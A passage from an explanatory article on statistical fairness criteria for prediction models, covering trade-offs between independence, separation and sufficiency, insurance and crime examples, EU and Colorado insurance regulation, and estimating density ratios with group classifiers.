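Penalising the independence gap also reduced the separation gap, and vice versa. Separation and sufficiency mostly did not improve together. The only positive result came from the German data, where penalising the sufficiency gap seemed to reduce the separation gap. The penalty barely reduced the sufficiency gap itself, probably because ordinary training had already made it small.

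The joint improvement in independence and separation may be less impressive than it looks, because a heavy penalty can shrink both gaps by making predictions less informative. In the extreme case, a model that predicts the same number for everyone satisfies both criteria. Hertweck and Räz did find that both penalties reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

Benger and Ligett studied how small the sufficiency gap of any predictor could be for each size of separation gap. They assumed that every variable has finitely many values and that the predictor uses only the features X and possibly random numbers. Under these assumptions, the smallest possible sufficiency gaps form a convex curve when plotted against the separation gap.

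If group and target are independent given the features, the curve slopes downward until it reaches full sufficiency. At one end, a constant prediction has no separation gap and a sufficiency gap equal to the target gap. At the other, a predictor that retains all the features satisfies sufficiency. Because the curve is convex, it is flattest near full sufficiency, so a model there may be able to reduce its separation gap considerably with a small loss of sufficiency.

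If someone processes a prediction further without using the group, the separation gap can't increase, but sufficiency can be lost. For example, S1 satisfies sufficiency, but if a school passes everyone whose S1 prediction is above 55, the students who pass have an average mark of about 59 in group 0 and 63 in group 1.

### Why ordinary training tends towards sufficiency

If the members of one group who receive a given prediction have targets that average 5 points above it, raising their predictions by 5 points would reduce their mean squared error by 25. Such gaps are why S3, for example, has an error 25 higher than S1's. When a model's error is already close to the minimum, such corrections can't reduce it much, so its predictions must be nearly right on average in each group.

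Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about yes-or-no targets. They define the sufficiency gap as the average difference between the target's mean at a prediction and its mean at that prediction within a person's own group. The excess error is the model's error minus that of the best possible predictor with access to both the features and the group. For squared error, they prove that

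sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error)

An excess error of 0.0001 guarantees that the gap is at most 0.04. An excess error of 0.01 guarantees only that it is at most 0.4, which is too weak to be useful for a yes-or-no target. The bound can't be improved much in general, because in some cases the gap shrinks only as fast as the square root of the excess error.

The theorem applies to any model, however it was trained, but the excess error is small only if there is enough data, the model is flexible enough, and the features reveal group membership well enough wherever it matters for the prediction. For a numerical target, the argument about corrections still holds, but it limits only differences in averages, not in spread.

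The condition about features matters because removing the sensitive attribute can make sufficiency impossible. Suppose the only feature is hours of study, with the same distribution in both groups, but group 1 gets higher marks. Any prediction from hours alone satisfies independence, so it can't satisfy sufficiency. Benger and Ligett generalise this using the identity. A prediction can't reveal more about the group than the features it comes from, so

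sufficiency gap ≥ separation gap + I(Y;A) − I(X;A)

If the features reveal less about the group than the target does, no predictor that uses only those features can satisfy sufficiency. In one simulation, the feature carried 0.035 units of information about the group and the target carried 0.044, so every predictor that used only that feature had a sufficiency gap of at least 0.009.

In real data, other features often make up for the missing attribute. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression models on 14 features of 48,842 adults to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. At every tenth of the score range, the confidence intervals for the groups' actual rates overlapped for both gender and race, even when the group attribute was removed from the features. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates were equal. But, consistent with the theory, more training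 data also reduced both the error and the sufficiency gap, and fewer features increased both.

The separation gap did not shrink with more data. Liu and colleagues prove that the most accurate predictor of a yes-or-no target has a separation gap of at least C × Q. The gap here is the average difference between the mean score of everyone with a person's outcome and the mean score of those with that outcome in the person's own group. Q is the average distance between a group's rate of yes outcomes and the overall rate, and C is the share of the target's variance that the features and group leave unexplained. For example, if two equally large groups have yes rates of 60% and 20%, Q is 0.2, and with a C of 0.5 the gap is at least 0.1. A model close to the most accurate one has nearly as large a gap.

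### The cost of separation

Perfect prediction satisfies separation, so requiring separation doesn't always reduce accuracy. The loss of accuracy depends on how much an imperfect model could gain by using group membership. Xu measures the usefulness of a prediction S by I(S;Y), the information it gives about the target Y, and its violation of separation by I(S;A | Y), the information it gives about the group A once Y is known. The separation-utility frontier is the greatest usefulness possible at each permitted level of violation.

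Xu proves that this frontier is concave if the user may choose between models at random and record which one made each prediction. When the choice is between two models, the usefulness and the violation are both weighted averages of the two models' values. Mixing can therefore reach any point on the straight line between them, and no mixture needs more than two models. On a concave frontier, each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers usefulness by at least as much as the previous one. The result holds for continuous and categorical targets, provided both quantities are finite.

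A second theorem identifies a case in which this loss of usefulness is unavoidable. The features must be independent of the group given the target, and the groups must overlap across target values. Under these conditions, no prediction that satisfies separation is more useful than the best one that ignores the group.

The exam example meets these conditions if the only feature is a practice test whose score equals the mark plus normal noise with a variance of 100. The test score satisfies separation and gives 0.58 bits of information about the mark. Averaging a student's test score with their group's mean mark produces S1, which gives 0.66 bits but has a separation gap of 0.13 bits. The theorem can fail without the overlap condition. If the target equals the group, for example, a model can predict the target from the group and still satisfy separation.

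Xu estimated frontiers on five datasets, all with categorical targets. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, allowing a very small violation preserved almost all of the usefulness, but usefulness fell steeply as the violation approached zero. On adult incomes and COMPAS, usefulness declined more gradually. The income data also fit the second theorem. A model without the sensitive attribute had almost no violation, and a model with it was more useful but clearly violated separation.

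Using a cutoff to convert predicted probabilities into yes-or-no answers can hide a violation of separation. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, several training methods appeared to satisfy separation fairly well after this conversion, but their predicted probabilities still depended on the group among people with the same true label.

Xu's estimates average the predictions within each combination of target category and group, so they can't be applied directly to a continuous target such as medical cost. Xu lists reliable estimation for continuous targets as an open problem.

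## Which criterion suits which decision?

One model can rarely satisfy all three criteria, so someone has to choose among them. The choice depends on why the groups' targets differ and how people will use the prediction, so an audit's three columns aren't enough to settle it.

### Independence

Suppose the examiners in the exam example wrongly took 10 points off every mark in group 0, and the two groups were equally able. S1, the most accurate prediction of the recorded marks, puts each student in group 0 ten points below an equally able student in group 1. S3, which satisfies independence, gives the two students the same prediction. An auditor can also measure independence without the recorded target, so errors in that target don't affect the measurement.

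Independence can suit a decision even when the target gap is real, if the gap is unjust. If group 0 gets lower marks because its schools had fewer teachers, a university may not want its admissions offers to pass that disadvantage on. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) objected to pricing insurance by credit score because it tends to produce higher premiums for consumers of color, which is a failure of independence.

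If the gap is real, though, independence rules out an accurate model, and the errors can hurt the worse-off group. Suppose a school offers tutoring to every student with a predicted mark below 45. With S1, 24% of group 0 qualifies, but with S3 only 8% does, because S3 overestimates that group's marks. Grazioso and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where clinicians don't want a model to predict an illness equally often in men and women if one sex has it more often.

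Xi and Yu add that independence "promotes laziness". A school could make careful predictions for group 1 and assign group 0 random numbers from the same distribution as those predictions, and independence would still hold.

### Separation

Xi and Yu prefer separation because a perfect predictor always satisfies it and because it gives developers a reason to reduce errors in every group. They hold that domain experts must decide whether the recorded target is accurate and fair, and if it is, developers must make sure that the model performs equally well across groups. On this view, separation suits decisions where the recorded target is reliable and a wrong prediction seriously harms the individual, as when a defendant is mistakenly rated high-risk.

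The drawback is that separation can require different treatment of people with the same expected outcome. Suppose two students, one from each group, both have an expected mark of 66. S2, which satisfies separation, is 82 for the student in group 0 and 72 for the student in group 1. If an advanced course admits everyone whose S2 is above 75, only the student in group 0 gets in.

A defender of separation can describe the same case differently. If the only feature is the practice test from the earlier example, S2 is the test score, and the course admitted the student who scored 82 and not the one who scored 72. Their expected marks are equal only because the most accurate predictor moves each score halfway towards the student's group average. So the dispute is about whether a group's average should count as evidence about one of its members.

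### Sufficiency

Under sufficiency, a user can interpret a prediction without knowing the person's group. The company behind COMPAS defended its scores on this basis, and Cleary's definition of test bias uses the same idea. The criterion suits decisions that depend on the expected outcome, such as how much money an insurer must set aside for a customer.

A crude model can satisfy sufficiency by using averages in place of information about individuals. Suppose an insurer charges each customer the average cost in their district. Each customer costs either $2,000 or $12,000 a year. In the north, 20% of customers are expensive, so the premium is $4,000. In the south, 50% are expensive, so the premium is $7,000. Within each district, both racial groups have the same distribution of costs, but 80% of group 1 lives in the south and 80% of group 0 lives in the north.

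Sufficiency holds exactly, because customers who pay the same premium have the same distribution of costs in both groups. Yet among customers who cost $2,000, those in group 1 pay about $6,100 on average and those in group 0 about $4,400. The insurer can pass a sufficiency audit without looking at health records, which might let it tell low-cost customers from high-cost ones.

### Reported crime as a target

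Separation and sufficiency both use the recorded target as the ground truth. In the Communities and Crime data, the target is reported crime, and some crimes are never recorded. Suppose two communities each have 100 violent crimes a year, and the police record 60 in the majority-Black community and 40 in the other. A model that predicts the records perfectly outputs 60 and 40 and satisfies both criteria.

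Measured against actual crime, the model violates separation because communities with equal crime get different predictions. It also violates sufficiency if the same recording rates apply elsewhere, because a prediction of 60 then means 100 actual crimes in a majority-Black community and 150 in one that is not majority-Black. The near-sufficiency that Steinberg and colleagues found in their crime model is therefore evidence only about recorded crime.

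An independence measure would reveal the gap between 60 and 40, but it would give the same result if the police recorded every crime and the majority-Black community really had more crime. The recorded gap may also be smaller than the real one if residents who distrust the police report fewer crimes. To check whether the recorded gap matches the real one, an auditor needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime.

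Using the model can make the crime records worse. If a city sends more patrols wherever predicted crime is high, officers there may record more of the crime that occurs, and the next model is trained on those records. Grazioso and colleagues warn of such feedback loops in automated systems generally.

### Insurance premiums and the European ban on using sex

Actuaries traditionally base a premium on expected cost, which leads to a form of sufficiency in which customers who pay the same should cost the same on average, whatever their group. They also argue that customers who are charged more than their expected cost may leave. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of women, who cost $11,000 a year on average, and men, who cost $8,000, and it knows nothing else about them. A single premium of $9,500 overcharges the men by $1,500. If half of the men then cancel, the average cost of the remaining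 customers rises to $10,000, and the premium has to rise too. The argument is weaker if the law makes cover compulsory and every insurer must ignore sex, because the men then have no cheaper option.

EU law once allowed both approaches. For new contracts after 21 December 2007, Article 5 of a 2004 directive prohibited differences in individuals' premiums or benefits that resulted from using sex as a factor. But its second paragraph let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

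The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used this exception, according to *CJEU* (2011), a case summary from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. On 1 March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012 (operative part of the judgment, reproduced by EU Monitor). The legal scholar Margarida Lima Rego calls the ruling a sharp turn away from the view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports.

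The ban restricts an input to the premium but doesn't require independence. If men drive more and an insurer charges by distance, men can still pay more on average. The ban can also prevent sufficiency. In the example above, women cost $3,000 more than men at the same premium of $9,500.

### Colorado's rule on insurers' models

Colorado's law applies to the results of a model as well as its inputs. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021) covers data such as credit scores and home ownership, and models that use them. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of data that correlate with race, sex or another listed characteristic produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, and that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

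This definition compares a gap in premiums with a gap in costs but gives no formula for the comparison. In the district example, customers in group 1 pay $1,800 more on average than customers in group 0 and also cost the insurer $1,800 more. On one reading of the definition, the insurer has done nothing wrong, even though low-cost customers in group 1 pay far more than low-cost customers in group 0.

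The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's requirements for life insurers to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025. Insurers that use external consumer data must have a system for detecting unfair discrimination by race, and must remedy any that the Division's prescribed tests reveal. The regulation requires testing only for race, although the statute also lists sex, religion and disability.

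The Colorado Division of Insurance has not yet adopted the tests. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing the tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and said that later reports should include them. But ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. The waiver now covers all three kinds of insurer and lasts until the Division adopts testing rules.

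Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* (September 2023), a life insurer would estimate each customer's race and use linear regression to test whether the premium per $1,000 of cover differs by race. The insurer could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. It would have to investigate further if a group's premium differed by at least 5% and the difference was statistically significant. The law firm Debevoise objects, in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), that estimating race adds substantial error.

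The draft departs from the statute's definition because its controls don't include losses. It tests a version of independence among customers with the same values for the controls. In the district example, with groups of equal size, the same test would flag the insurer because group 1's average premium of $6,400 is 16% above the overall average of $5,500.

The further investigation would then find no unfair discrimination. The insurer would fit the premium to all of its pricing variables, once with race and once without, and any change in the coefficient of an outside variable would count as unfair discrimination. In the example, the district alone determines the premium, so adding race changes no coefficients. The same happens whenever the premium is an exact linear function of the variables in the regression.

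Many other states have adopted broader principles from a 2023 model bulletin by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, according to Actuarial Review. Connecticut may go further. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

### What the EU AI Act leaves open

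The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take appropriate measures. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to measure bias. Providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, those who interpret EU non-discrimination law have to choose the criterion and the metric. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. As adopted in 2024, that list includes systems for pricing life and health insurance.

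Non-discrimination law gives some guidance. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A failure of independence can be evidence of a disadvantage, and under the EU's race equality directive such evidence can shift the burden of proof to the organisation that made the decisions. But neither equal nor unequal outcomes are enough to settle whether discrimination occurred, and courts decide case by case whether a disadvantage is justified.

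### How the public judged a kidney tool

Telukunta and colleagues asked members of the public how fair they found the tool used to advise transplant surgeons on kidney offers. They recruited 85 people online in December 2023 and kept the 83 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw ten donors, with ten potential recipients for each. Tables listed every recipient's age, race and gender, the tool's predictions of waiting time and risk of death, and the surgeon's decision. For each donor, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the tool was between older and younger recipients, between women and men, and between Black recipients and others.

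The researchers assumed that each rating reflected a weighted sum of the three gaps, and estimated the weights that best fitted the ratings. They didn't ask participants which criterion they preferred.

| Comparison | Weight on independence | Weight on separation | Weight on sufficiency | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 7 |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 7 |
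| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1 |

They conclude that the public strongly prefers separation and sufficiency, and considers the tool fair by gender and race but unfair by age. The evidence for a preference is weak. Equal weights would be 0.33 each, and only the weights for race are far from that. In simulations where participants were evenly split between the criteria, the criterion that the method identified as preferred changed from run to run. The published formula also gives the smallest of the three gaps a score of 1, but the rest of the model treats a score of 1 as the most unfair. Because the target is the surgeon's decision, the weights don't show how people would judge predictions against what happened to patients.

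The ratings of 7 and 1 are estimates from the same model, not averages of the participants' answers. Telukunta and colleagues argue that differences by age are medically justified, because age strongly predicts death on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, so they don't take the low rating for age as a reason to change the tool. They advise the network that runs it to explain the medical reasons to the public.

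## How does a classifier estimate the density ratios?

After choosing a criterion, an auditor has to measure how far a model departs from it. Each criterion requires two densities to be equal, so their ratio must be 1 at every value that occurs:

independence ratio = p(s | A=1) / p(s | A=0)

separation ratio = p(s | y, A=1) / p(s | y, A=0)

sufficiency ratio = p(y | s, A=1) / p(y | s, A=0)

Steinberg and colleagues avoid estimating the densities by rewriting each ratio in terms of the probability that a person belongs to group 1.

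### From densities to odds

Bayes' rule gives the density of predictions in group 1 as

p(s | A=1) = P(A=1 | s) × p(s) / P(A=1)

The formula for group 0 has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels p(s), the density of predictions among everyone, and leaves

independence ratio = [P(A=1 | s) / P(A=0 | s)] ÷ [P(A=1) / P(A=0)]

The first bracket contains the odds that someone with prediction s belongs to group 1. The second contains the base odds, which depend only on the group sizes. If O(s) stands for the odds given s and O for the base odds, the independence ratio is O(s) / O.

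For separation, we apply Bayes' rule among people with the same target:

p(s | y, A=1) = P(A=1 | y, s) × p(s | y) / P(A=1 | y)

This time p(s | y) cancels. Swapping Y and S gives the formula for sufficiency:

separation ratio = O(y, s) / O(y)

sufficiency ratio = O(y, s) / O(s)

Each ratio measures how much one more piece of information changes the odds of group membership, and the corresponding criterion holds if the odds never change.

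Take the insurance customer from the start, with a predicted cost of $7,950 and an actual cost of $8,412. Suppose 400 of the insurer's 1,000 customers are women, and three group classifiers give these probabilities that the customer is a woman:

| Information used | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes only | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Prediction | 0.50 | 1 |
| Actual cost | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.75 | 3 |

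The independence ratio is 1 / 0.67 = 1.5, so a prediction of $7,950 is 1.5 times as dense among women as among men. The separation ratio is 3 / 1.5 = 2, so among customers who cost $8,412, that prediction is twice as dense for women as for men. The sufficiency ratio is 3 / 1 = 3, so among customers with that prediction, a cost of $8,412 is three times as dense for women as for men. These calculations don't use the customer's own sex. If the auditor coded men as group 1 instead, each ratio would become its reciprocal.

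### How errors carry over

Dividing O(y, s) and O(y) by the base odds doesn't change their quotient, but it turns each of them into a density ratio:

separation ratio = [p(s, y | A=1) / p(s, y | A=0)] ÷ [p(y | A=1) / p(y | A=0)]

The separation ratio is thus the joint ratio, for S and Y together, divided by the ratio for Y alone. The sufficiency ratio is the joint ratio divided by the ratio for S alone. For the customer above, the joint ratio is 4.5, the ratio for Y is 2.25 and the ratio for S is 1.5, so the separation ratio is again 2 and the sufficiency ratio is again 3.

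An error in either classifier therefore carries over to the ratios computed from it. If the classifier given both numbers outputs 0.80 instead of 0.75, its odds are 4 instead of 3, and the separation and sufficiency ratios are both a third too high. If the classifier given the actual cost also outputs 0.55 instead of 0.60, the separation ratio is about 3.3 instead of 2. Errors in the same direction partly cancel, so if the second classifier had output 0.65, the separation ratio would have been about 2.2.

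Errors in the classifier's probability change the ratio most when that probability is close to 1. A probability of 0.99 gives odds of 99, and 0.999 gives odds of 999, so a difference of less than 0.01 in the probability multiplies the ratio by about ten. Almajed and colleagues suggest that probabilities above 0.999 are one reason different group classifiers can give different results for the same model. At a probability of exactly 1, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

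### The algorithm

The method of Steinberg and colleagues needs only the three columns Y, S and A. With ten folds, it works as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into ten equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train three classifiers on the other nine. One predicts A from S, one predicts A from Y, and one predicts A from both.
3. Use the three classifiers to predict a probability of group 1 for each person in the fold set aside.
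4. Repeat for the other folds, so that everyone gets three probabilities from classifiers that never used that person's record in training.
5. Convert the probabilities to odds and compute each person's three ratios.
6. Average each ratio over everyone.

Independence needs only the classifier given S. If q(s) is its output, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups, then

mean independence ratio = (n₀ / n₁) × average of q(s) / (1 − q(s))

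The other two averages use the ratios of odds above, without the factor for group size. The same probabilities can also estimate mutual information.

Held-out folds matter because a flexible classifier can memorise its training records, which makes its probabilities for those records useless. A decision tree that gave each training record its own leaf would output 0 or 1 for all of them, so the odds would be zero or infinite even if the two groups had identical distributions.

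The correction for group size is easy to get wrong. With 400 women and 600 men, a classifier that finds no difference between them should output 0.4, the share of women, for every customer. If it outputs 0.5 instead, the independence ratio is 1 / 0.67 = 1.5 everywhere, and the auditor reports a disparity that comes only from the group sizes. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) points out that AdaBoost, a method that builds a classifier in small steps, typically starts from 0.5, which implies a false difference when the groups differ in size.

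The opposite mistake is to correct twice. Many programs can weight the records so that both groups count equally in training. The odds then already reflect groups of equal size, so the auditor shouldn't also divide by the base odds. In the separation and sufficiency ratios, the group sizes cancel if both classifiers used the same weights.

If there are more than two groups, one classifier can output a probability for each of them. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) develops this approach for any number of distributions. To compare two groups, an auditor divides one group's probability by the other's and corrects for the sizes of the groups.

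The R package fairmodels compares two groups at a time. Its source code, *Regression metrics*, assigns 1 to the group that the user marks as privileged and compares every other group with it. For each pair, it rescales Y and S, fits three logistic regressions and averages the ratios. It fits and predicts on the same records, which probably matters little in a large dataset because a logistic regression with two or three coefficients can't memorise thousands of records.

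The package's documentation for *fairness_check_regression* calls the approach experimental and warns that the logistic regressions may not converge, which might mean that group membership is highly predictable. For example, if every woman's prediction is above $9,000 and every man's is below, a steeper curve always fits better, so the slope grows without limit and the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

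### Why the loss must be proper

A classifier can assign most people to the right group and still give poor ratios, because the ratios depend on its predicted probabilities. Training must therefore minimise the average of a proper loss, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one.

Suppose 75% of the customers with certain values of Y and S are women, and the classifier outputs q for all of them. Logistic regression uses the logarithmic loss, with an expected penalty of

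−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.75, so the loss is proper. The absolute error is not proper, because its expected penalty, 0.75(1 − q) + 0.25q, falls steadily as q rises. Training therefore pushes q towards 1. The resulting classifier labels all of these customers as women and is correct for 75% of them, but its odds are infinite instead of 3.

Proper losses have the same ideal answer but penalise departures from it differently. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, shows that the logistic loss and several other common losses penalise errors at small ratios more than errors at large ones. His formula for the logistic loss, with groups of equal size, implies that the penalty for a small error of a given size at a ratio of r is proportional to 1 / (r(1 + r)). If two sets of values are equally common in group 0, the penalty for an error of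 0.1 is 40 times as large where the ratio is 0.5 as where it is 5.

This is a poor fit for the fairness method, because large ratios can dominate an average. Zellinger designed losses that give more weight to large ratios. These losses improved the choice between models in tests on texts, images and sensor signals, but the tests didn't involve fairness.

### When logistic regression is exact

Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a straight-line function of the inputs. This is exactly right if predictions are normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. The logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus (s − μ)² / (2σ²), where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. When we subtract group 0's from group 1's, the terms in s² cancel, which leaves

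log of the independence ratio = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²] × [s − (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2]

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives the version for several inputs, which covers the classifier that uses Y and S together. This version requires the inputs to have the same variances and correlations in every group.

The exam example meets these conditions. The two groups are equally large, so the base odds are 1, and the log odds of belonging to group 1 are:

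| | Given S | Given Y | Given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.2(s − 55) | 0.1(y − 55) | 0.2(s − 55) |
| S2 | 0.05(s − 55) | 0.1(y − 55) | 0.1(y − 55) |
| S3 | 0 | 0.1(y − 55) | 0.2(y − s) |

For S1, the odds given both the prediction and the mark equal the odds given the prediction alone, so sufficiency holds. For S2, they equal the odds given the mark alone, so separation holds. For S3, the log odds given the prediction alone are zero, so independence holds.

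Consider again the student in group 1 whose three predictions were 66, 72 and 61, and suppose the student gets a mark of 70. The exact ratios are:

| | Independence ratio | Separation ratio | Sufficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 = 66 | 9.03 | 2.01 | 1 |
| S2 = 72 | 2.34 | 1 | 1.92 |
| S3 = 61 | 1 | 1.35 | 6.05 |

A ratio of 1 for one student isn't enough to establish that a criterion holds. For example, a student with an S1 of 55 has an independence ratio of exactly 1, although S1 violates independence.

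### When it needs a squared term

If the groups' variances differ, the terms in s² no longer cancel, and the log ratio contains

s² × [1 / (2σ₀²) − 1 / (2σ₁²)]

A logistic regression on S alone can't represent this term. In the earlier example with doubled distances, both groups have a mean prediction of 55, but the variance is 50 in group 0 and 200 in group 1. The true independence ratio is 0.5 at a prediction of 55, 2.7 at 70 and 10 at 75. Because the means are equal, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of zero. The classifier then outputs 0.5 for everyone, every estimated ratio is 1, and the auditor wrongly reports that independence holds.

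Steinberg and colleagues objected to comparing averages because averages miss differences in spread, but a linear group classifier can miss them too. Adding s² as a second input solves the problem here because the log ratio is a linear function of s and s².

The fairmodels package uses only linear terms, which don't fit an example in its own documentation. The example simulates a feature with mean 500 and standard deviation 100 in group A, and mean 400 and standard deviation 200 in group B. The target is 1.5 times the feature plus noise, so the predictions are also more spread out in group B. At a prediction of 750, the true ratio of A's density to B's is about 2.3. At 1,350 it is about 0.015, because almost everyone with a prediction that high is in group B. With only a linear term, the fitted ratio must either rise or fall across the whole range. It rises here because A has the higher mean,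 so it is above 1 at 1,350.

Real data can have the same problem. In their second 2020 paper, which uses group classifiers to train fairer models, Steinberg and colleagues compared linear classifiers with ones that included quadratic terms. On the crime data, the linear version performed poorly, which they attribute to systematic bias in its estimates because the classifier was too simple. The quadratic version worked best of the methods they tried. On the law school data, the linear version was mostly adequate.

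A full set of quadratic terms for the classifier given both numbers consists of S, Y, S², Y² and the product S × Y. The product is needed if, for example, predictions follow the target more closely in one group than in the other.

Other distributions need other terms. *A Semiparametric Functional Generalized Linear Model for Multi-Population Data* (2026) notes that y and log y suit gamma distributions, which take only positive values and have a long upper tail. An auditor of medical costs might therefore include the logarithm of the cost. More terms let the classifier fit more complicated differences but make the estimates less stable, especially if one group is small. If the distribution is unknown, an auditor can refit the classifier with different terms and check whether the ratios change much.

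### Calibration

A group classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed shares, so that 90% of the people to whom it assigns a 0.9 probability of being in group 1 do belong to that group. If only 75% do, the odds should be 3, but the classifier's output implies 9. Even a classifier trained with a proper loss can be miscalibrated, because its functional form may be wrong or it may have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

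An auditor can sometimes correct the probabilities afterwards. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe, 2015), written for particle physics, proves that one can recover the exact density ratio from a classifier's output even when its probabilities are wrong, provided that the output always rises, or always falls, as the true ratio rises.

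Isotonic regression can make this repair. It replaces each output with an observed share of group 1 among people with similar outputs, and never gives a higher output a lower share. In the example above, it would replace 0.9 with 0.75. The auditor should fit the regression on held-out data. If everyone with the highest outputs belongs to group 1, their repaired probability is 1 and the ratio is again infinite.

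Isotonic regression never reverses the order of a classifier's probabilities, so it can't fix a classifier that ranks people wrongly. The classifier itself has to change. In the fairmodels example, the linear classifier gives people with a prediction of 1,350 a higher probability of being in group A than people with a prediction of 750, but the people with a prediction of 750 are actually more likely to be in group A.

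Cranmer and colleagues also advise against tree-based classifiers for small datasets when the true ratio varies smoothly. Trees divide people into blocks and give everyone in a block the same probability, so the estimated ratio jumps from one block to the next. Cranmer and colleagues recommend classifiers with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. Logistic regression also has smooth outputs.

Calibration isn't enough to make a classifier useful. In the exam example, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because half of all students are in group 1, but it doesn't distinguish the groups at all. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) describes how the expected value of a proper loss splits into calibration error and refinement. Refinement reflects how well the outputs distinguish the groups.

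### When a weak classifier looks like a fair model

Steinberg and colleagues warn that a ratio near 1 may mean either that the model satisfies the criterion or that the group classifier is too weak to find the violation. The doubled distances are an example of the second case. The best possible classifier given S would identify the group with a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares it gets right in each group) of 66%. The linear classifier does no better than guessing, and its ratios match those of a fair model.

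A balanced accuracy well above 50% on held-out data is good evidence that the groups differ in the inputs. An accuracy near 50% could result from either similar groups or a weak classifier.

A weak but calibrated classifier can understate a violation of independence but, apart from sampling error, cannot produce a false one. If the prediction is independent of the group, no function of the prediction carries information about the group, so a calibrated classifier must output the base rate for everyone.

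For separation and sufficiency, a weak classifier can also create a false violation, because each ratio has a second classifier in its denominator. For example, S2 satisfies separation, so for a student with a mark of 70, the odds are 4.48 whether they are conditioned on the mark alone or on both the mark and the prediction, and the true ratio is 1. Suppose the classifier that uses both is accurate, but the one that uses only the mark outputs 0.5 for everyone. The estimated separation ratio is then 4.48 / 1 = 4.48, and the auditor wrongly reports a large violation. If instead the classifier given both ignores the prediction and uses only the mark, every estimated separation ratio is 1, even if the model violates separation.

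Using the same kind of classifier with and without the prediction as an input can still produce false violations of separation. Suppose the groups' targets have the same mean but different variances, and a model outputs the squared distance of the target from that mean. Separation holds, because the target determines the prediction. But a linear classifier given only the target can't distinguish the groups, while one given both the target and the prediction can use the prediction as the missing squared term. The two classifiers' odds then differ, so the estimate wrongly indicates that separation fails. If both classifiers include squared terms, the false violation disappears.

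Cranmer and colleagues propose a check that can reveal when a classifier is too weak. To check independence, an auditor would weight each person in group 0 by the estimated ratio at that person's prediction. If the ratios are right, group 0's weighted predictions have the same distribution as group 1's, and a new classifier can't separate the groups. If the first classifier missed a difference, its ratios are too close to 1, so the weights change little and a stronger classifier can still separate the groups. If the two groups' predictions already have the same distribution, the stronger classifier can't separate them even without the weights. With the doubled distances, the auditor would find the difference by adding a squared term to the new classifier, but not by fitting another straight line.

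For separation, the auditor can run the check on both the joint ratio and the ratio for the target alone. If either fails, the auditor could miss a real violation or find one that doesn't exist.

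## What do the averaged ratio and mutual information each measure?

The group classifiers give each person a density ratio, but an auditor usually wants one number for the whole model. Steinberg and colleagues proposed two, the mean ratio and mutual information. When the criterion holds, the mean ratio equals 1 and mutual information equals 0, but the same violation can score very differently on the two measures.

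### The mean ratio and the chi-square divergence

Suppose an auditor knows the exact densities. Let p₁(s) and p₀(s) be the densities of predictions in groups 1 and 0. Averaging the ratio p₁/p₀ over everyone means averaging it within each group and weighting by group size:

mean independence ratio = P(A=0) ∫ p₀ (p₁/p₀) ds + P(A=1) ∫ p₁ (p₁/p₀) ds

In the first integral p₀ cancels and leaves ∫ p₁ ds, which is 1. The ratios of people in group 0 therefore average exactly 1, however much the groups differ. The second integral is ∫ p₁²/p₀ ds, which is closely related to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the chi-square divergence:

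χ² = ∫ (p₁ − p₀)²/p₀ ds = ∫ p₁²/p₀ ds − 1

Substituting this gives

mean independence ratio = 1 + P(A=1) × χ²

For separation, the same steps apply among people with the same target y. Let χ²(y) be the chi-square divergence between the groups' predictions at that target. The ratios there average 1 + P(A=1 | y) × χ²(y), and averaging over all targets gives

mean separation ratio = 1 + P(A=1) × (average of χ²(y) over group 1)

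The formula for sufficiency is the same with predictions and targets swapped.

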